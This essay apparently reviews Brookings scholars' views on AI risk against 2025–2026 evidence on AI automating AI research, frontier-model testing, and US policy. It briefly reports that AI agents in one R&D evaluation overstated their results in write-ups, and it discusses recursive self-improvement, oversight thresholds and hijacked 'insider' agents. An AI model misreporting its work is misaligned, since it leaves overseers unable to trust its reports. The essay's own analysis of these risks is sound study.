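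MacCarthy replied that exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite system, and he thought it was already ending in AI. The industry seemed to have recognized in 2024 that bigger training runs brought diminishing returns. OpenAI had downgraded its GPT-5 project to GPT-4.5, which made up answers about 37 percent of the time, compared with nearly 60 percent for its faster and cheaper GPT-4o. But OpenAI's newest reasoning models made up answers more often than earlier ones. Companies now hoped to improve their models by giving them more computing time to answer each question. MacCarthy wrote that the gains from this were smaller and limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where reinforcement learning works well because the answers are known in advance.

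MacCarthy's most quotable figure comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body. Of 475 AI researchers surveyed, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question was only about whether that method would work, so a researcher who expected a new technique to succeed in three years would have given the same answer as one who expected no general intelligence this century. By then the companies were also doing more than scaling, as his own remarks about reasoning models show.

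The experts MacCarthy cites disagree about what current AI lacks. Gary Marcus wants a return to symbolic reasoning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that deal directly with the world, not only with language. David Silver and Richard Sutton want agents to learn from data they generate by acting. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. Vallor may be right, but the paper clip machine could be dangerous without feeling anything. MacCarthy ends his discussion of timing with LeCun's 2024 forecast that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades". A note under the essay lists Meta as a donor to Brookings, with the usual disclaimer. In any case, someone worried about the risk could accept a forecast as loose as "years".

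Later data contradict the claim that language models had stopped improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. The best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. The acceleration began in April 2024, 15 months before MacCarthy's essay, and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. MacCarthy identified the source of the new gains but badly underestimated their size.

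His narrower point about checkable answers needs a different test. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which the best score had been about 5 percent in July 2025. Few readers of the essay in 2025 would have expected so large a gain, but it came in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

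The Remote Labor Index provides more direct evidence. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the paid professional. The projects have no answer key, so someone has to judge the results. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that gains are confined to fields with known answers. It is not general intelligence either, since the model still fell short on most projects, and Anthropic's figures put GPT-6 Astra at only about 21 percent.

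### Can AI agents do AI research?

General intelligence could lead quickly to something far more capable if AI systems took over improving AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. MacCarthy traces the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI agents increasingly speed up AI research. He rejects it for now, writing that there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents are close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician.

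This claim was too strong even in July 2025. That month, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on how far such automation could go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes leading companies as already using their own systems to speed up research. Anthropic also tests each new model by having it make the training code for a small AI system run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. A result on one narrow task proves little about research in general, but it is some evidence.

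By April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was making the code about 52 times faster. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had independently carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, after a rather vague prompt. If a technician is someone who runs experiments that other people designed, AI agents had passed that level within a year of the essay.

Anthropic also tested agents on work a technician would not normally do. It gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method could close. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the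 scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing which experiment to run is harder than running it. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with 24 experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The models and experts decided what to try, and the same coding agent carried out everyone's choices. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, that efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

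Anthropic's best-known figure covers the whole company. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from 1 percent in March. Claude worked with people on more than 90 percent of it and was fully autonomous in none. The figure warrants some caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, "leads" is a matter of judgment, and the company sells Claude.

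The best evidence for MacCarthy's position comes from tests of whether AI can invent new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether AI agents could discover a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15 percent of the published method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. In a research contest between models run by Prime Intellect, an AI company, newer models chose and carried out experiments better than older ones, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

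These results show that AI could not yet replace a good researcher. They don't support the claim about technicians, because a normal technician would not have invented the human method either. It is also unclear how much the pace of progress depends on invention. Anthropic argues that most advances are incremental, since researchers usually scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, agents that only execute well could still speed up research a great deal.

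The companies' reports on whether this has happened conflict. In October 2026, as Decrypt reported, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in an interview published the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

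Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend 11 weeks there, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough check so far. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

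That last figure is uncertain, and readers can't check much of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. MacCarthy made this point earlier, and it still has some force. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

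Some readers drew much larger conclusions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A doubling on well-specified tasks does not establish that each improvement will bring a larger one, or that the acceleration will extend to inventing new methods. METR's evidence makes the one-year forecast conceivable but not necessarily likely, and it weakens MacCarthy's assurance that there is "still plenty of time" much more than it supports that forecast.

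### What follows if general intelligence is closer

MacCarthy writes that developing general intelligence looks extremely risky until researchers make progress on alignment. He can recommend waiting only because he thinks there is time for that progress. If he believed general intelligence was close but kept his other views, the danger he sees would be a reason to act sooner, and the shortage of money would be a reason to move some of it toward alignment now.

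This follows even if general intelligence is not imminent. The time left has to be longer than the time needed to solve the technical problem, pass laws and build agencies that can enforce them, and nobody knows how long any of these will take. California alone needed a year to get from a vetoed bill to a narrower law. MacCarthy repeats a remark attributed to the computer scientist Andrew Ng in 2015, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison was reasonable when nobody was close to building general intelligence, but it doesn't help us decide when to start preparing.

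Faster AI research makes the timing harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that such speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. AI can also speed up safety research, but companies decide how much to use it for that. Reuters reported that about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work that served both safety and capability as capability. Even so, the share is modest for a company that describes the danger in much the same terms as MacCarthy does.

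His essay also doesn't explain how policymakers would know when to stop waiting. Anthropic has at least tried to define a threshold. As Cotra explains, its safety policy sets one that is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A legislature could adopt a similar trigger without accepting anyone's forecast, provided someone other than the company took the measurements.

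Even if MacCarthy is right that general intelligence is decades away, his essay addresses only the risk from systems that pursue the wrong goals. It leaves out people who use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's three July 2026 models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, but treats all three as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

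## Federal AI policy and the testing of frontier models, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI gave its models those ratings itself. In 2026, officials in Washington considered whether the government should also test such models and be able to stop a release. CTI scholars had already complained that companies have too much influence over the rules for AI and that the people it affects have too little.

Turner Lee tends to ask who is included in decisions about AI. In the 2025 podcast episode *What experts and the public think about AI*, she discussed a survey with Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center. Nearly 60 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 17 percent of the public. About two-thirds of the public thought AI would eliminate jobs over the next few decades, compared with about 40 percent of experts. But more than half of each group worried about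 bias, and similar shares wanted more personal control over AI.

Turner Lee worried that private interests would shape a law if experts were absent when legislators drafted it. But she would not consider experts alone sufficient. In Pew's survey, half of the male experts thought AI designers took women's views into account, compared with only about a quarter of the female experts. Her AI Equity Lab at Brookings brings in people with direct experience of fields such as health care and criminal justice.

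She made a similar argument about federal rules that December. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), she told a Washington audience that the country faced "another digital divide, an AI chasm" unless policymakers updated the rules on access, safety and participation. She thought AI had grown without the steady regulation that shaped telecommunications and the early internet.

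In *The empty national AI policy framework*, from the spring of 2026, Wheeler and his co-author, Baer, wrote that the Trump administration's framework addressed outcomes but ignored who has the power to control them. This criticism is in slight tension with effects-based regulation, which also starts from outcomes. But Wheeler had always wanted an agency that could make companies change what they do, and without one, regulators can only record outcomes.

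### The June 2026 order on testing

By that spring, some in the administration supported a compulsory government check of models before release. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO got right* reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", the comparison Anderljung and colleagues had made in 2023. In May, President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. He signed another version in early June.

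The signed order made testing voluntary and provided for a government benchmark to determine when a model's hacking abilities cross a dangerous threshold. Just Security considers the benchmark a sound basis for mandatory testing and criticizes the administration for not requiring it. The benchmark also matters for Wheeler's approach, because rules about effects can prevent harm only when a test predicts the effect. A good hacking benchmark would be one such test, but it would not measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

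The White House released the order about 20 minutes before Turner Lee and Elham Tabassi began recording *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026), a podcast about the pope's letter on AI, so their remarks are first reactions. Tabassi by then directed Brookings's separate Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative. Turner Lee described the order as being about how far the government should validate frontier models before they go to market, and asked Tabassi whether that was right.

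Tabassi replied that the order asked for a voluntary framework, and she doubted it had "any teeth" for stopping a release. Turner Lee agreed, but a couple of minutes later she raised a different problem with the order. Her first reaction to testing potentially very dangerous models was "yes, we should", because nobody wants technology that someone can turn into a weapon against other countries or a country's own people. But she feared the same thing could happen if the government alone had complete oversight. She said officials could use the tools for more surveillance and to identify people the country had made clear it did not consider part of "the fabric of our society".

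She did not explain how oversight would lead to surveillance, and running a test doesn't by itself give an agency a new way to watch anyone. The most likely route is through what the testers learn. If an agency finds that an unreleased model can break into phones, the developer needs to know so it can add safeguards, but an intelligence service might prefer to keep the ability and use it. An administration could also decline to test for an ability it wanted, such as picking individuals out of crowds. People outside the government can't object to such decisions if they don't see the tests or the results.

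The order did not create that kind of control, since companies could refuse the tests and still release their models. Agencies can also buy surveillance software whether or not they test frontier models, so keeping them out of testing would not protect the people Turner Lee had in mind. Protecting them would require limits on surveillance itself. Her warning applies more strongly to a compulsory scheme, which is the direction Tabassi's objection leads. Such a scheme can be enforced only if someone can block a release, and Turner Lee would not want the government to hold that power alone.

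She would not leave it to the companies either. In the same answer she worried about "a handful of companies" designing a world to suit themselves. That points toward independent testers, like the outside auditors in SB 1047, though she did not propose any in the podcast. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a Brookings commentary published a month later, suggests another way to divide the power. AI executives had offered to share oversight with the G7 governments through a common standards body. The commentary recommends accepting the offer, provided governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. This would partly meet both objections. But somebody would still have to examine each unreleased model, and civil society groups can check that work only if they have access to the model or the full results.

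In the podcast, Turner Lee talked mostly about harms that AI already causes, such as those from algorithms that decide who gets credit or qualifies for a hospital's program. She wanted people to be able to reverse faulty decisions, and she welcomed the pope's call for existing employment laws to work. But she also listed safety and security alongside consumer protection as problems that policymakers had not resolved, which she had not done in her 2023 statement to the Senate.

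### Data centers and jobs

Turner Lee and West wrote two essays together that July about the effects of AI on people's towns and paychecks. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) discusses the campaign to stop construction of the huge computing facilities that AI requires. At least 15 states had considered a pause, and at least 100 localities had approved one. New York's governor had suspended state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using 50 megawatts or more. Residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, and in Memphis the NAACP had sued Elon Musk's xAI over the turbines at its site.

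Turner Lee and West think a pause can help if officials use the time to gather data, make companies disclose more and negotiate with residents. Otherwise, they say, the anger will return when the pause ends. They want companies to sign agreements with the communities where they build, and they want enforceable protection for other electricity customers, because some companies have so far only pledged to cover the costs. They also advise legislators to "resist the impulse to stop technology" and warn that broad long-term bans could damage the digital economy.

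In 2023, Villasenor showed the same dislike of stopping technology when he opposed a moratorium on training large models. But most of his practical objections don't apply to data centers. States and towns already have authority over permits and land use, a legislature can define the banned projects by megawatts, and a developer can't hide a building the size of several football fields. Two objections still apply, the harm from delay and the risk that the work will go elsewhere. Turner Lee and West raise versions of both, noting that slower construction won't reduce the demand for computing power.

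Their main condition is that a pause should produce something, and the signers of the 2023 pause letter had tried to meet it with their plan for shared safety protocols. Someone who accepts a pause on building in Maine so that residents can study the water supply can't reject a pause on training just because it is a pause. They would have to object that six months was too short to write useful protocols, or that the danger was too remote to justify a pause.

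A bill in Congress nearly combines the two kinds of moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing large AI data centers until Congress passes comprehensive legislation on AI safety and prosperity. The bill covers facilities used to develop AI models at scale, so it would restrict future training by limiting where it could happen. Turner Lee and West report that the bill has gained little support, partly because legislators in both parties fear losing ground to China. They don't discuss whether limiting computing power would make AI safer.

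The other July essay, *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* (2026), asks for better information and more training. Turner Lee and West expect AI to affect jobs more gradually than many people fear, but they admit that estimates vary widely, which they blame on federal statistics designed for an industrial economy. Agencies publish little about how quickly companies adopt AI, how it changes hiring and firing, or how often employers replace staff with contractors. The companies have much of this information but treat it as proprietary. The essay doesn't say whether the law should make them release it, although the better public data it asks for depends on someone doing so.

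Turner Lee and West want training courses tied to local demand and certificates that workers can take from one region to another. Their examples of promising programs come from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. According to a note under the essay, all four companies donate to Brookings, and no donation influenced the essay. The overlap may mean little, since these are large employers with many programs to choose from, but a critical example or two would have made the essay more convincing. Wheeler was much more critical of three of these companies in 2023.

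West's other publications show similar priorities. His own list, *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, includes titles from May 2025 to January 2026 on data centers, job losses, self-driving cars, AI companions and a possible AI bubble. None of these titles mentions catastrophic risk. Brookings's *Future of Work* page lists another piece, published two days after the data center essay, in which he argues that organizations will need departments to manage relations with AI and robots.

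### The September 2026 accord

By the fall, the center was discussing existential risk again. On September 21, CTI's podcast released *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026), in which West discussed safety proposals with Wheeler and Bill Galston, another Brookings scholar. That month Brookings also published *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026), a collection by scholars from across the institution. Fourteen months earlier, MacCarthy had been glad that policymakers were moving on from the subject. The renewed discussion does not show that CTI scholars believe in the danger, but it is a change from 2023, when none of them appears to have written even an essay about the extinction statement.

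On September 29, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) connects the standards to growing calls for tighter limits on powerful AI. The accord asks for four layers of controls on frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord also leaves room for later federal legislation.

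Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Like his 2023 plan, the accord gives industry a part in writing the rules, but it omits the agency that would have had the power to change and enforce them.

Independent audits could address part of that objection if someone other than the companies decided what the auditors check. But an auditor who finds a serious failure also needs to report it to someone with the power to act, and the companies' commitments are voluntary.

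By then MacCarthy was also calling for more legal measures within the AI development process, according to the description of his Tech Policy Press op-ed on Brookings's *Center for Technology Innovation* page. Such measures would apply before a product reaches the public. In 2023 his first priority had been money for agencies that enforce existing laws against people who misuse AI.

### Attacks by people using AI agents

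Cyberattacks by people using AI agents complicate any plan to deal with present harms first and catastrophic risk later. They fit Wheeler's group of old-fashioned abuses, since breaking into a computer was a crime long before AI made it easier. But the same ability is also a catastrophic risk. SB 1047 covered the most damaging cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the June order's benchmark concerns hacking. An attack on a dentist's patient records may use the same model and many of the same techniques as an attack on a power grid.

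Security experts offer some support to the scholars who would start with today's problems. Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) reports that in September, experts disputed "AI doomer" predictions and said that people can test these systems and largely control them with familiar security measures and policy choices. For example, a hospital that updates its software and limits who can log in is safer from both petty thieves and hostile governments.

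But most of that protection has to be in place before the attack. Prosecution does little against an anonymous attacker in another country, and fining a hospital does not make its patients' records private again. So enforcing existing law afterward is not enough, even for a harm that is already common. The government cannot decide whether to act before or after someone gets hurt based only on whether a danger is present or catastrophic.

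Familiar security measures may also protect less as models improve, and the June order's benchmark could help show when this happens. Testing frontier models would not stop every attacker, because some could use open models or buy resold access. Wheeler raised the problem of open models in 2024, arguing that "pirate AI" would escape a license for the biggest systems. Large developers can do more about resold access, since they can check customers' identities and cut off suspicious accounts. Testing also gives defenders a warning. If open models remain weaker than the leading ones, an ability found in a frontier model may take a while to become widely available. Software makers could use that time to find and fix the weaknesses first, provided that the testers tell them.

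Turner Lee discussed a related danger in *Addressing 'insider' AI agents with Camille Stewart Gloster* (2026), an October 5 podcast episode about AI agents and Gloster's book *The Insider You Built*. An insider here is an agent that an organization installs and trusts with its own systems. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets whatever access it has, so a bank or hospital has to limit what its agents can reach as well as keep intruders out.
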